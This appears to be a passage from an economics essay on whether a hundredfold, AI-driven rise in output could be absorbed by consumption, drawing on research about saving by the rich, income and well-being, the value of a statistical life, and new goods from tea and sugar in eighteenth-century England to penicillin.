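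But richer households concentrated their spending on different things. When Chai and colleagues sorted households into 50 income groups and averaged the budgets within each group, the average budgets stayed diverse at incomes where individual budgets were narrowing. One household might spend its extra money on travel, for example, and another on its garden. This fits badly with the idea that everyone satisfies the same wants in the same order. People may roughly share their first priorities, food and heating, but their tastes diverge once those are met.

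Because of such differences in taste, variety is more valuable than an economist would infer from total sales. Chai and colleagues illustrate this with a Mr Brown and a Mrs Jones, who have equal incomes and both buy a necessity and two luxuries, but prefer different luxuries. An economist who looked only at total sales could mistake them for two identical people who like both luxuries equally. In the model, people with distinct tastes gain more from additional variety than two such identical people would, and the difference can be very large. A rich society might therefore need many new kinds of goods, each appealing to only a few people.

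Li (2021), in *An Engel Curve for Variety*, used household data from India to estimate a model of how many varieties of food people buy. In the model, people want variety because more of the same food is worth less and less to them, but variety is harder to obtain in some places than in others. Households that spent more did buy more varieties. But Indian diets became more diverse between 1983 and 2009 mostly because variety became easier to obtain, so a comparison of rich and poor Indians in 1983 would not have predicted most of the increase.

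### Do the rich run out of things to buy?

Vollrath also pointed out that Bezos reinvests most of his income. If rich people save because they have run out of things to buy, consumption might stall long before output grows a hundredfold.

Saving is hard to compare across incomes because people save more in good years and less in bad ones. A household with a temporarily high income will look both rich and thrifty, even if households that are rich over a lifetime save no more than others. In *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004), Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes therefore used education, consumption and earnings in other years to identify households with high long-run incomes. In three American surveys, they found that saving rates ranged from zero in the bottom fifth of households by income to more than 25% in the top fifth. Richer households also appeared to save more of each extra dollar.

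Later studies agree only in part:

- Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* describes research that puts the saving rate of top American earners 10 to 20 percentage points above that of the bottom 90%.
- *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared Americans' wealth in 2022 with their lifetime earnings. The ratio was consistently high only in the top one or two tenths of lifetime earners.
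- *Saving behavior across the wealth distribution* used Norwegian administrative records and found that wealthier households saved no larger a share of their income, unless the calculation included increases in the value of assets they already owned.

The Norwegian result matters for the comparison with Bezos because a rise in Amazon's share price makes him richer without the economy producing anything that he then declines to consume. Anyone who counts such gains as income will conclude that the very rich consume almost none of their income, and will overstate how much output it would take to give everyone else the same.

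Rich households can save more than poor ones without having run out of things to buy. Dynan and colleagues simulated households that all had the same tastes and still wanted to consume more. In a version with uncertain incomes and medical bills, and a government guarantee of a minimum standard of living, working-age households with low incomes saved nothing and those with high incomes saved 16.8% of their income. The rich saved to protect themselves against lost income and medical bills, while the poor could rely on the guarantee. Adding a wish to leave money to children raised saving by the rich slightly.

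Saving at the rates found in the top fifth would not reduce consumption by much. If households save 10% of their income today and would save 25% after a hundredfold increase, their consumption would still rise 83-fold. Vollrath's objection holds only if people with incomes of $3 million a year would behave like Bezos rather than like today's top fifth. We cannot tell from these studies whether they would, because most people in the top fifth have incomes far below $3 million.

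### Goods that not everyone can have

Some of what the rich buy could not go to everyone, however productive the economy became. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in the 1970s, because getting them depends on a person's position relative to others. Prime land is the usual example. If a lake has room for 100 houses, the 100 families who will pay the most live beside it. When all incomes rise a hundredfold, the price of a lakeside plot may too, but there is still room for only 100 families. Statisticians would record inflation in land prices and no extra output.

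Vollrath allowed that Bezos's houses might be worth 60,000 times as much as his own, but part of the price is for the site, so this doesn't mean 60,000 times as much building. Davidson's calculation kept prices constant, which is a fair way to value what one person buys but not what everyone tries to buy at once.

Other people's time is scarce in a similar way. Someone with 100 times the average income can pay 100 people the average income to cook, drive, clean and sew for them. If everyone had that much money, nobody would do the work for the old wage, and each person could still have, on average, only one person's working hours. The rich can have large staffs because other people are poorer than they are. Machines could do much of the cooking and driving, and then everyone could have the meals and journeys, but not a large human staff.

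Suppose, for illustration, that a third of what the top 0.1% spend goes on sites and human service. Giving everyone as much of everything else as they buy would absorb a 53-fold increase in output, rather than the 80-fold increase the table above suggests.

Rivalry can also have the opposite effect and absorb a great deal of output, if people want a bigger yacht than their neighbour's and shipyards can build yachts of any size. Everyone ends up with a larger yacht and the same rank as before. Keynes thought such wants might be insatiable. That would help explain where the output goes, but it would be a less attractive answer to Patel's further question, "to what end?"

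### Getting rich together

Richer and poorer households compared at one date face the same prices, shops and goods on sale, but all of these would change if everyone became rich together. People who get rich under present conditions may also be unusually patient or keen on accumulating money, and the rest of the population might spend a windfall more freely.

In some periods most households did get richer at once, though slowly, so economists can check whether comparisons between richer and poorer households predicted what happened. For quality, they did fairly well. Bils and Klenow found that the goods for which richer households paid much more were generally the ones whose average price rose fastest between 1980 and 1996, as the whole population's consumption grew. People were buying what slightly richer people had bought before them. The researchers estimated that quality rose by about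 3.7% a year. Bils's later study, *Measuring the Growth from Better and Better Goods*, put the figure for durables at 5.8% or more. Even at 5.8% a year, quality would take about 80 years to rise a hundredfold.

Comparing richer and poorer households does not show how saving would change if everyone became richer. If each household saved a larger share of its income as it became richer in absolute terms, a century of growth should have raised the American saving rate, but Dynan and colleagues note that it did not rise. The saving rate of the less wealthy 90% of families fell from 7% in 1979 to minus 7% in 2007, according to Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington. Americans whose incomes would have made them rich in 1900 found plenty to spend their money on. New goods or a wish to keep up with the neighbours may explain this, and either would make Bezos's saving a poor guide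 to a world in which everyone had millions.

The range of goods on sale would probably change most. Firms introduce more new products where demand grows faster, and Jaravel's *Unequal gains from product innovations* found that the added competition also held down the prices of older ones. Millionaires are few today, which limits what firms find worth developing for them. With billions of customers that rich, firms could spread development costs over far more buyers, and many products that nobody makes now would be worth making.

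## What surveys and the value of life reveal about extra income

The spending of the rich shows that people can find uses for a lot of money, but not how much those uses are worth to them. Someone might buy a third house and hardly notice the difference. Some researchers have tried to measure the benefit more directly by asking people with different incomes how they feel, or how much money they would want. Others look at how much money people would give up to stay alive.

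### Does well-being level off?

The best-known evidence that extra income stops mattering comes from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment or worry. They also rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

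Daily feelings improved with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, but ratings on the ladder kept rising. People earning $90,000 to $120,000 placed themselves 0.23 of a rung above those in the next band down, and people earning over $120,000 were another 0.23 higher.

The plateau in daily feelings may have come from the yes-or-no questions. Most people at every income already gave the most positive answer, so the answers could hardly improve further as income rose. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, instead used a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". The study collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who were prompted by phone at random moments to say how they felt. Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below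 it. The participants were not a representative sample, though their incomes closely matched the national distribution.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, to find out why their results differed. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found a plateau in the phone data, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. This group's happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then barely changed. The three researchers suggested that more money does little to relieve the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement and clinical depression. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

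Even the plateau among unhappy people is uncertain. Arslan (2024) pointed out in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* that the researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the new data. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a straight line fit about as well as a bent one. If the curve flattened at all, it flattened above $200,000, where there were few observations.

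All these differences are small. Median happiness at an income of $250,000 was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than at $15,000, and the correlation between happiness and log income was 0.09. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites studies of American and German time-use data in which income did not predict how happy people felt during the day.

### What the straight line implies

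If well-being rises linearly with log income, each doubling of income adds the same amount, as under logarithmic utility. In the phone data, one doubling added about 1.2 points out of 100, so the 6.6 doublings in a hundredfold increase would add about eight points. In the Gallup data, a roughly fourfold difference in income went with a difference of 0.64 rungs on the ladder, after adjusting for age, health and other circumstances. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add 2.1 rungs and take the average American from 6.8 to 8.9.

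This would greatly improve how people judge their lives and modestly improve how they feel from moment to moment. But the line must eventually flatten, because the ladder stops at 10. The average American would reach the top after about ten doublings of income, or a thousandfold increase, even if further income still made life better.

The straight line also helps show how steeply marginal utility falls. If reported well-being measures utility and people consume what they earn, logarithmic utility implies that raising income from $80,000 to $250,000 should add about two-thirds as much well-being as raising it from $15,000 to $80,000. With θ at 2 it should add only about a sixth as much, and with θ at 4 less than 1%. The phone data fit logarithmic utility much better. This counts against the idea that people quickly tire of the goods available at any one time, at least up to incomes of about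 $200,000.

However, income provides more than consumption. In the phone study, people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the relationship between income and well-being. A household with savings can leave a bad job or pay for an unexpected repair, and it benefits from that security even if it buys nothing extra. Some of the benefit of income may also come from being richer than other people, which growth cannot give to everyone.

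The logarithmic pattern may also reflect how people make judgements. Kahneman and Deaton compare it to Weber's law, which holds that people notice percentage changes in things like brightness and loudness rather than absolute ones. If people judge their incomes in the same way, their survey answers could rise by the same amount with each doubling of income even if each doubling were not equally useful to them.

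### People with millions

The phone data cover incomes from $15,000 to $250,000, or about four doublings. After a hundredfold increase, the average adult would have $3 million a year, far beyond that range. To include richer people, *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compares ordinary earners with 2,129 millionaires surveyed in 2012 and with 49 people from the 1983 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, each worth more than $125 million.

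The wealthy were much more satisfied with their lives than even people earning over $500,000 a year. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale, while the wealthiest groups scored close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people with middle and low incomes.

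The original study of those 2,129 millionaires, *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), found less striking differences. It divided them into four groups, from those worth $1.5 million to $2.9 million up to those worth at least $15 million. Average satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97, and only those worth more than $8 million were more satisfied than the lowest group.

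If money alone explained why millionaires are so much more satisfied than ordinary earners, having several times more money should make a clearer difference among millionaires. Other differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. Killingsworth's ordinary earners were all employed Americans, while the millionaires came from 17 countries and only a quarter lived in the United States. More than a third of the millionaires also reported earning less than $50,000 a year, so current income cannot explain why they were more satisfied than ordinary people who earned more.

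Donnelly and colleagues also found that millionaires who had earned their wealth were slightly more satisfied than those who had inherited it or married into it. The surveys may therefore partly reflect pride in an achievement. Happier people also tend to earn more later, so some of the relationship probably comes from happiness raising income.

In a second survey, 2,026 millionaires rated their happiness on a ten-point scale and said how much more wealth would make them happier. About 37% of those below 10 said no increase would raise their rating by even one point. Most of the others were asked how much wealth it would take to reach a 10. The most common answer was ten times their current wealth, followed by five times and then double. People worth over $10 million gave much the same answers as people worth $1 million.

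Trammell and Jones assume that the very richest people are already satiated. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes them as saying that Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos "presumably have a marginal utility from additional consumption spending that is zero". The satisfaction of the people on the *Forbes* list is consistent with this, because they may benefit greatly from what they already spend but gain nothing from spending more.

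### When everyone gets richer

Comparing people at one date cannot separate the benefit of a higher income from the benefit of having more than others. Comparing countries helps, because a country's average income can rise without changing anyone's rank within it.

*What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, by the economist Betsey Stevenson, reviews evidence that each doubling of income goes with about the same rise in life satisfaction, both between countries and between households within them. If people cared only about their income rank within their own country, people in richer countries would be no more satisfied than people in poorer ones. But richer countries also have better health care and more freedom, so income may not explain the whole difference.

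Changes over time are less consistent. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found that both daily feelings and life satisfaction improved as countries grew richer. But in the United States, the share of people who call themselves very happy has fallen since the early 1990s, while average income has risen. Stevenson thinks this may be partly because most of the income gains went to people who were already rich, and because people became lonelier. Americans' average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020.

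The American case shows that consumption can keep growing when happiness does not. People buy things for convenience, out of habit or because their neighbours have them, and may not feel any better a year later. Even flat happiness data would therefore not show that people would decline to buy extra output, though such data would make it harder to answer Patel's other question, about what the output would be for.

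### How much would an ideal life cost?

Economists often assume that people have unlimited wants. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno tested this by asking 7,860 people in 42 community samples to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would need for it. The choices ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make someone the richest person in the world, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*

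Fewer than 25% of people chose $100 billion as their ideal amount of money, and most chose $10 million or less. Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire* reports that a majority chose $10 million or less in 86% of the countries surveyed, and that in some countries the ideal was as low as $1 million.

These sums are too small to absorb a hundredfold increase. If $10 million earned 4% a year after inflation, it would provide $400,000 a year indefinitely, about 13 times the average adult's income today. An income of $3 million a year, about 100 times the average, would take $75 million. But the minority with unlimited wants could still consume much more. If three-quarters of people stopped at 13 times today's average, the remaining quarter would have to consume about 360 times today's average for total consumption to rise a hundredfold.

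The answers are probably a poor guide to what people would turn down. At 4% a year, the $1 million that was enough in some countries provides only $40,000 annually, which many people in rich countries already earn. Respondents may have been thinking of a sum on top of their wages, or just picked a number that sounded large. Someone who chose $10 million as enough for an ideal life might still accept another $10 million. Others might avoid the $100 billion option because they don't want the attention and responsibility of being the richest person in the world, but they wouldn't stand out that way if everyone became rich.

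According to CUSP, economists who responded to the survey raised a different objection, that new wants replace old ones as people get richer. As evidence, they cited work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues based on American surveys from 1975 to 1991. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, replied that this work had used highly selective parts of the data, and reanalysed the full set of 11,865 people.

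Neither survey could ask about goods that nobody had thought of. A member of the Golden Horde, asked to describe an ideal life, might honestly have said that a thousand horses was enough. The survey answers are evidence of how much people want of the goods they already know, so they are more relevant to the intensive margin than to the extensive one.

### What people would give up to stay alive

Trammell and Jones try to avoid this limitation by inferring the benefit from choices people make at different dates, when different goods are on sale. They use the value of a statistical life, or VSL, which measures how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Then 10,000 workers would receive $10 million for one extra death, so the VSL is $10 million.

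A person who dies loses all the utility they would have had from the rest of their life. The VSL expresses that loss in dollars:

VSL = lifetime utility ÷ marginal utility of a dollar

The VSL can therefore rise because life has become better or because an extra dollar has become less useful. Trammell and Jones separate the two with interest rates. Suppose that people value enjoyment 1% less for every year they have to wait, but can earn 5% interest by saving. If they were content with how much they were saving, they must have expected an extra dollar to become about 4% less useful to them each year. This gives:

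growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + impatience − interest rate

In preliminary slides from March 2026, they applied this to the United States from 1940 to 2024. The VSL grew 6.0% a year in current dollars, the interest rate averaged 4.7%, and they assumed an impatience rate of 1%. Lifetime utility therefore grew 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. With an alternative VSL series that rises in proportion to income, it grew about fivefold.

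The conventional method, which assumes a fixed utility curve, gives only about a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest the difference arises because new and better goods raised the utility ceiling. Their method doesn't require a list of new goods. It also doesn't require a correction for inflation, because the VSL and the interest rate are both in current dollars. Its scale has a natural zero, the utility people assign to being dead, which makes "sevenfold" more meaningful than it would be for an ordinary utility function.

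The result depends heavily on the interest rate. Trammell and Jones start from the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. They add one percentage point because investors accept a lower return on bills that are so safe and easy to sell. The table shows how the fivefold estimate changes with this addition.

| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 as a multiple of 1940 |
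|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9x |
| One point higher (baseline) | 5.1x |
| Two points higher | 2.2x |
| Three points higher | 1.0x |
| Four points higher | 0.4x |

Adding two percentage points brings the estimate close to the conventional doubling, and stocks have returned far more than two points above Treasury bills. In a June 2026 working paper, Trammell and Jones put the increase at "more than a factor of five", but report that adding four points would turn it into a fall of more than half. Each percentage point added to the assumed rate of impatience offsets one of these extra points.

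The VSL is hard to measure. Masterman and Viscusi (2018, *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*) found that it rises roughly in proportion to income across international surveys. After they adjusted for other differences between the studies, it rose by only 0.65% to 0.80% for each 1% rise in income. If the true figure were 0.7% and real incomes grew 2% a year, the fivefold increase would shrink to about threefold.

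The timing of the gains is also strange. In the sevenfold estimate, lifetime utility rises nearly ninefold between 1940 and 1980, then falls by about a fifth by 2024. If new goods explain the rise, it is hard to see why life would have become worse in the decades when the internet and smartphones arrived. The odd timing may come from the data, since the VSL figures up to 1980 are based on the wages of young men in the census, while the 2024 figure is the Department of Transportation's for the whole population. Trammell had warned in an earlier essay that little could be learned from combining the two.

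That essay lists other reasons why people might have demanded more money to risk their lives. They may have stopped believing in heaven, or learned that jobs like coal mining were more dangerous than they had thought. Savers may also have underestimated how fast an extra dollar would lose its usefulness. Trammell took the result as weak evidence for each of these explanations and for faster growth in utility. Even if utility grew that fast, new goods may not be the only reason, because the method also counts changes in health, crime, pollution and political freedom.

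If the baseline estimate is nevertheless right, the marginal utility of an inflation-adjusted dollar was about the same in 2024 as in 1940, even though consumption growth of 2% a year would have raised consumption about fivefold. In the Forethought formula, marginal utility stays constant only when the range of goods grows as fast as consumption, so the range would also have grown about fivefold over those 84 years. For an extra dollar to stay equally useful in the scenario Patel asks about, the range would have to grow a hundredfold in ten years.

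## How the range of goods widened in the Industrial Revolution

Besiroglu told Patel that the Industrial Revolution brought products totally different from earlier ones in "pretty much every main sector of the economy", not just more crops and more houses in the old style. He credited new technology, new methods of production and new trade routes. This is a precedent for the direction of change but not for its speed, since no society has ever widened its range of goods a hundredfold in ten years.

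The Industrial Revolution usually means the period from about 1760 to 1840, when British manufacturers replaced hand tools with machines driven by water and steam. Erdil's example of what it produced was antibiotics, which doctors could not prescribe until the 1940s. He and Besiroglu were therefore describing a span of nearly two centuries. Consumption changed much more in the second century than in the first, and Besiroglu's claim fits the second far better.

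### What people had in their homes

When someone with property died in seventeenth-century England, appraisers often listed the movable belongings for the court that proved the will. Historians have used thousands of these probate inventories to find out who owned what. UMass Dartmouth's *Ownership of consumer goods in England, 1660-1760* (2018) presents the best-known study, by Lorna Weatherill, which used 2,902 inventories from six years between 1675 and 1725. Over that half-century, a growing share of households owned books, pictures, earthenware and mirrors. The number of shops also tripled between the late seventeenth century and 1759, to 137,000, or about one for every 45 people, according to one estimate in Reviews in History.

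Historians came to call this a consumer revolution, but they were puzzled by how people could afford it, because average real income in England rose by less than 20% between 1600 and 1750. The historian Jan de Vries proposed that an "industrious revolution" had also taken place. In his account, families wanted the new goods so much that they worked more days a year and sent more women and children out to earn, so household income rose although daily wages did not. If he is right, Besiroglu has a strong case, since people who give up free time to buy something new are not satiated.

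Clark (2010) rejected both revolutions in *The Consumer Revolution*. Farm workers' working days rose by only about 10% between 1600 and 1850, and even a doubling of women's and children's work would have added only another 10% to earnings. Clark argues that houses look fuller in later probate records because the people recorded were richer. In four English counties, the share of men whose estates went through probate fell from 37% before 1640 to 16% in the 1740s, and those who dropped out were mostly poorer. Among will-makers who farmed, there were 1.4 yeomen (fairly prosperous farmers) for every labourer or smallholder in the early 1600s, and 4.6 after 1700. Since richer people own more pictures, the later records would show more pictures even if people at each level of wealth owned no more than before.

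This is a serious objection to any comparison that starts in 1600. It weakens Weatherill's comparison less, because the share of men in probate had fallen to 23% by the 1660s, so about two-thirds of the decline came before her first sample year. It also cannot explain the arrival of goods that even the richest houses lacked in 1600, such as teapots.

Pauper inventories cover people whom probate mostly missed. Parish officials sometimes listed the belongings of people on poor relief, which the parish would take over later, usually when the person died. Roughly two-fifths to half of the population received relief at some point in their lives, though the paupers with inventories were mostly old or sick. Harley, in *Consumption and poverty in the homes of the English poor, c. 1670-1834*, compared 60 pauper inventories from Kent with those of labourers who left enough to go through probate. The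 table adds figures for the "middling sort", the farmers, traders and craftsmen who ranked between the labourers and the gentry.

| Share of Kent inventories that list... | Middling sort, 1720–49 | Labourers, 1700–49 | Paupers, 1700–49 | Paupers, 1770–1834 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a chest of drawers | 59% | 53% | 8% | 41% |
| a looking glass | 52% | 39% | 16% | 45% |
| a clock or watch | 54% | 22% | 4% | 50% |
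| things for making or serving tea | 27% (includes coffee and chocolate) | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| knives and forks | 13% | 0% | 0% | 18% |

By the end of the period, paupers in Kent were about as likely to own a clock as their middling neighbours had been two generations earlier, and much more likely to own a teapot. One couple on relief in Maidstone had two tea tables, a lacquered tea board, six small pictures and a 30-hour clock in their front room. The samples are small, with only 22 pauper inventories in the last column, and Kent was a rich county close to London. In Dorset, only 9% of paupers in the later period had a clock or watch and none had a chest of drawers, though 59% had things for tea.

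These goods reached the poor in large numbers only after about 1770, when the middling sort had owned many of them for decades. That timing fits poorly with de Vries's argument. In *Domestic Production and Consumption in Poor English Households, 1670-1840*, a later study of more than 450 pauper inventories from Essex and Norfolk, Harley (2023) found that poor households acquired the new goods and carried on baking and spinning at home. This also conflicts with de Vries, who expected families to give up such work as they specialised in earning money for new goods.

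Theft trials provide a third kind of record. In January 1795, the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, charged Ann Hawkins with stealing goods from a lodging room, including a feather bed, a looking glass in a walnut frame, a brass candlestick and a tin kettle. *Consumption conundrums unravelled* (Horrell, Humphries and Sneath, 2015) uses such cases from 1750 to 1821 to trace which goods people had in their homes. It separates the effects of prices, incomes and fashion on what people owned, and finds that all three mattered. The court records are weighted towards goods in demand, because thieves had to sell what they stole. About half the victims were ordinary people.

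Clothing made up about half of the thefts, according to Pod Academy's *Did fashion drive the industrial revolution?*, an interview with Horrell. Stockings show how a fashion spread. At first the rich wore silk stockings and poorer people wore worsted, a woollen yarn. When cotton stockings came in, everyone bought them, though the rich kept their silk ones as well. Watches spread to poorer people once silver plating made them cheaper. Umbrellas began to appear among the stolen goods as sleeves and buckles went out of fashion.

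### What tea and sugar were worth

Import records give evidence of consumption that doesn't depend on who left a will or who was robbed. The English could not grow sugar cane, tea or coffee, so imports minus re-exports give a fair measure of what they consumed. Annual sugar consumption rose from about 2 pounds per person in the 1660s to about 23 pounds in the 1790s, while tea rose from almost nothing in 1690 to 2 pounds. Adjusted for general inflation, the price of sugar fell from 32 pence a pound in 1600 to 8 pence in 1800, and the price of tea fell 91% between 1690 and 1800. Smugglers also brought in a good deal of tea that customs officers didn't count, especially when duties were high, so some of the recorded growth was probably legal tea replacing smuggled tea.

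By the end of the eighteenth century, tea and sugar had changed what people ate and when. An English writer remarked in 1722 that breakfast used to be more substantial, with milk, ale or beer, and cold roast meat. Tea with bread or pastry replaced that meal. Sugar also let people keep fruit as jam through the winter.

Hersh and Voth, in *Sweet Diversity*, estimated what these goods were worth to the people who bought them. They asked how much income a person with access to tea, coffee and sugar could lose before being no better off than someone who had the full income but no access. For small shares of spending, a simple formula gives roughly the right answer:

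gain ≈ ½ × S ÷ η

S is the share of spending that goes to the new goods, and η (eta) is the percentage by which people cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If η is 0.4 and demand follows a straight line, the price would have to rise by 250% before people stopped buying. The purchases people value most are therefore worth up to 250% more than their price, and those they value least are worth only their price, so the average gain is 125% of spending. The three goods made up 8.7% of spending in 1801, so the gain would be about 11% of income.

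Hersh and Voth had to estimate η from historical prices and quantities, and their estimates vary a good deal. One version used naval wars, which raised the price of shipped goods for reasons unrelated to consumers' tastes. It implied that people bought more sugar when its price rose, so Hersh and Voth used the figure for tea and coffee instead. Most estimates from this first method put the gain at 10–14%. A second method, which other economists had developed to value personal computers, fits a utility function to prices and purchases over the whole two centuries and puts the gain at 7–9%. Hersh and Voth settled on a gain of about 10% of income by 1800, and possibly more.

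Low values of η don't explain how much sugar consumption grew. Between the 1650s and 1800, the real price of sugar fell by a little under half. With η at 0.4, that should have raised consumption by a little over a quarter, but consumption per person rose about elevenfold. Something else must have increased demand. Tea, which the English drank sweet, is the obvious candidate, and Hersh and Voth also suggest that people formed a habit. If the fall in price had caused the whole increase, η would be about 4 and the formula would put the gain near 1%. The 10% figure therefore measures what the goods were worth to people who had grown up with them, and someone in 1600 might have paid much less to try them.

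Even 10% is a large gain by later standards. Hersh and Voth cite estimates that the internet was worth about 2% of income, and that all the extra variety in American imports between 1970 and 2000 was worth 2.2–2.6%. They think early new goods were worth more because people had so few others. Adding tea to a diet of porridge and beer makes more difference than adding an apple-flavoured cereal to a supermarket shelf. This explanation is reasonable, but it counts against Besiroglu's argument because it implies that variety also has diminishing returns. The Forethought formula counts every new good as equal to the old ones. If later goods are worth less, the range has to grow faster than the formula suggests to keep extra consumption worthwhile.

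### How much of it was new?

By 1800, in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, English working families were spending nearly a tenth of their budgets on sugar, tea and coffee, plus a little more on tobacco. Most of the rest still went on things their great-grandparents would have recognised, such as bread, meat, beer, rent, fuel and clothes.

The answer also depends on what counts as new. Tea was a new kind of drink in England, hot and mildly stimulating, and more beer could not replace it. Sugar was an older good that English kings were eating in the twelfth century, though it took another 500 years to reach their subjects. Looking glasses and feather beds also spread from richer homes to poorer ones. Cotton stockings were an improved version of worsted ones, brighter and easier to wash. Most of these purchases were new to the households that made them, which is enough to put them on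 the extensive margin and supports Besiroglu, but few were new kinds of goods, as tea was.

Factory production before 1840 was also less varied than his description suggests. Its great success was making cloth, which people had always bought, far cheaper. Railways gave passengers something no number of horses could, but most of the network was built after 1840.

Working families had little extra income to spend on goods of any kind. The economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) that the average British working family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Robert Allen reported in *Engels' pause* (2009) that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12%. Much of the extra income went to the owners of factories and machines, who invested a large part of it. Other historians are more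 optimistic about wages, but they also think the gains were slow before about 1840.

Families with so little to spare mostly wanted more and better food, and warm clothes. Pod Academy mentions skilled workers in Derbyshire in the 1840s who owned a few of the new goods but no decent table linen, at a time when many families struggled to feed their children. If wages had been higher, such families would have consumed much more output along the intensive margin, by buying more and better versions of familiar goods.

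Poor families may have taken up tea, a new good, out of necessity rather than preference. David Davies, a country rector who collected the budgets of farm labourers, argued in 1795 that they drank tea as a cheap substitute because they could no longer afford milk, or malt to brew beer. Hersh and Voth infer what people liked from what they bought at the prices they faced, so their method does not count the loss of milk.

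Most of the early goods that were new to Europeans already existed elsewhere. People in China had drunk tea for many centuries, and people in the Americas had smoked tobacco and grown cocoa and potatoes. European ships brought these goods to new buyers. Sugar became cheap largely because planters in the Caribbean forced enslaved Africans to produce it, so part of the English consumer's gain came through terrible harm to them, which no estimate of English welfare includes. Besiroglu listed trade routes among his causes, but for the world as a whole, trade is now a much smaller source of new goods. It can still bring existing goods to people who cannot yet get them, but no unvisited continents remain to supply new crops like tobacco or potatoes. An economy a hundred times larger would have to invent its new goods.

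### From Rothschild's abscess to penicillin

In the summer of 1836 Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, had an abscess on his lower back when he travelled to Frankfurt for his son's wedding. Surgeons opened it, the infection spread, and he died at 58. He could have bought any quantity of anything then on sale, but he needed an antibiotic, and no patient received penicillin by injection until 1941.

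Rothschild's death illustrates Besiroglu's point more clearly than the Kent inventories do. He could pay for any doctor in Europe, but more of the medical care then available made no difference. A century later, a labourer with the same infection would probably have lived.

Most of the goods that separate modern households from those of 1800 arrived in the hundred years after 1870, which the economist Robert Gordon calls a special century in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). American homes went from candles, oil lamps, wells and wood stoves to electric light, running water and central heating. The United States had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and more than 26 million, or almost one per household, by 1929. In 1940, 44% of homes had a mechanical refrigerator, and by 1970 nearly all did. Washing machines, telephones, radio, films, television and air travel also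 came in this period. Besiroglu's phrase about every main sector is fair here, because transport, food storage, housework, medicine and entertainment all changed in kind.

Economists struggle to measure how much the range of goods widened. The economic historian Brad DeLong's index of human technological capability rises 27-fold between 1870 and today, about twice the proportional increase of the previous five thousand years. But the index covers only necessities and conveniences. DeLong declines to estimate the increase for luxuries and culture, which include many of the new goods.

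Gordon is less hopeful about what this history implies. A house can gain running water only once, and he finds that after 1970 rapid change was mostly confined to entertainment, communication and computing. If he is right, the century after 1870 is a poor guide to how many important goods remain to be invented. But he was assessing what human researchers had achieved by 2016, and a large number of automated researchers might do better.

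The Rothschild case also exposes an ambiguity in the idea that new goods would "absorb" extra output, since a new good can be very valuable and still take few resources to make. Penicillin may have been the most valuable new product of the twentieth century, yet a course of it now costs a few dollars. It is a very good answer to Patel's "to what end?", but it hardly helps with his other question, about where all the output would go. Cars changed daily life less than not dying of an abscess did, but they took enormous quantities of steel, rubber, fuel and road. For consumption to rise a hundredfold, people would need new goods that are worth having and that also take a lot of resources to make.

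### More people as well as more goods

Besiroglu's claim that the Industrial Revolution didn't just bring more of the old products is true, if at all, only for the average person. Total output of the old products rose a great deal because England's population almost tripled between 1750 and 1850. Farmers at home and abroad had to supply nearly three times as much food to keep the English as well fed as before, and builders had to put up houses for the additional families.

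Nunn and Qian found that the potato's arrival in Europe, Asia and Africa significantly increased population and the growth of cities. Unlike tea and sugar, the potato had this effect because it gives more calories per acre than grain. Much of the benefit therefore went into feeding additional people rather than making existing ones richer.

The best long-run figures for the whole world come from the Maddison Project at the Groningen Growth and Development Centre (GGDC), whose *Maddison Project Database 2023* covers 169 countries up to 2022. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024) dates the acceleration of the world economy to the years after 1820. GlobeChart's *Long-Run GDP per Capita*, which draws on the Maddison series, puts average world GDP per person at $1,102 in 1820 and $15,200 in 2020, both in 2011 dollars. World population grew from about 1.04 billion to 7.8 billion over the same period.

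| | 1820 | 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.04 billion | 7.8 billion | 7.5x |
| Output per person | $1,102 | $15,200 | 14x |
| World output | $1.1 trillion | $119 trillion | about 100x |

The world economy has already grown about a hundredfold once. This took 200 years from 1820, at an average of 2.3% a year, and people found uses for the output. The figures for 1820 are rough because few governments collected statistics then, but an error of a fifth or so would not change the conclusion.

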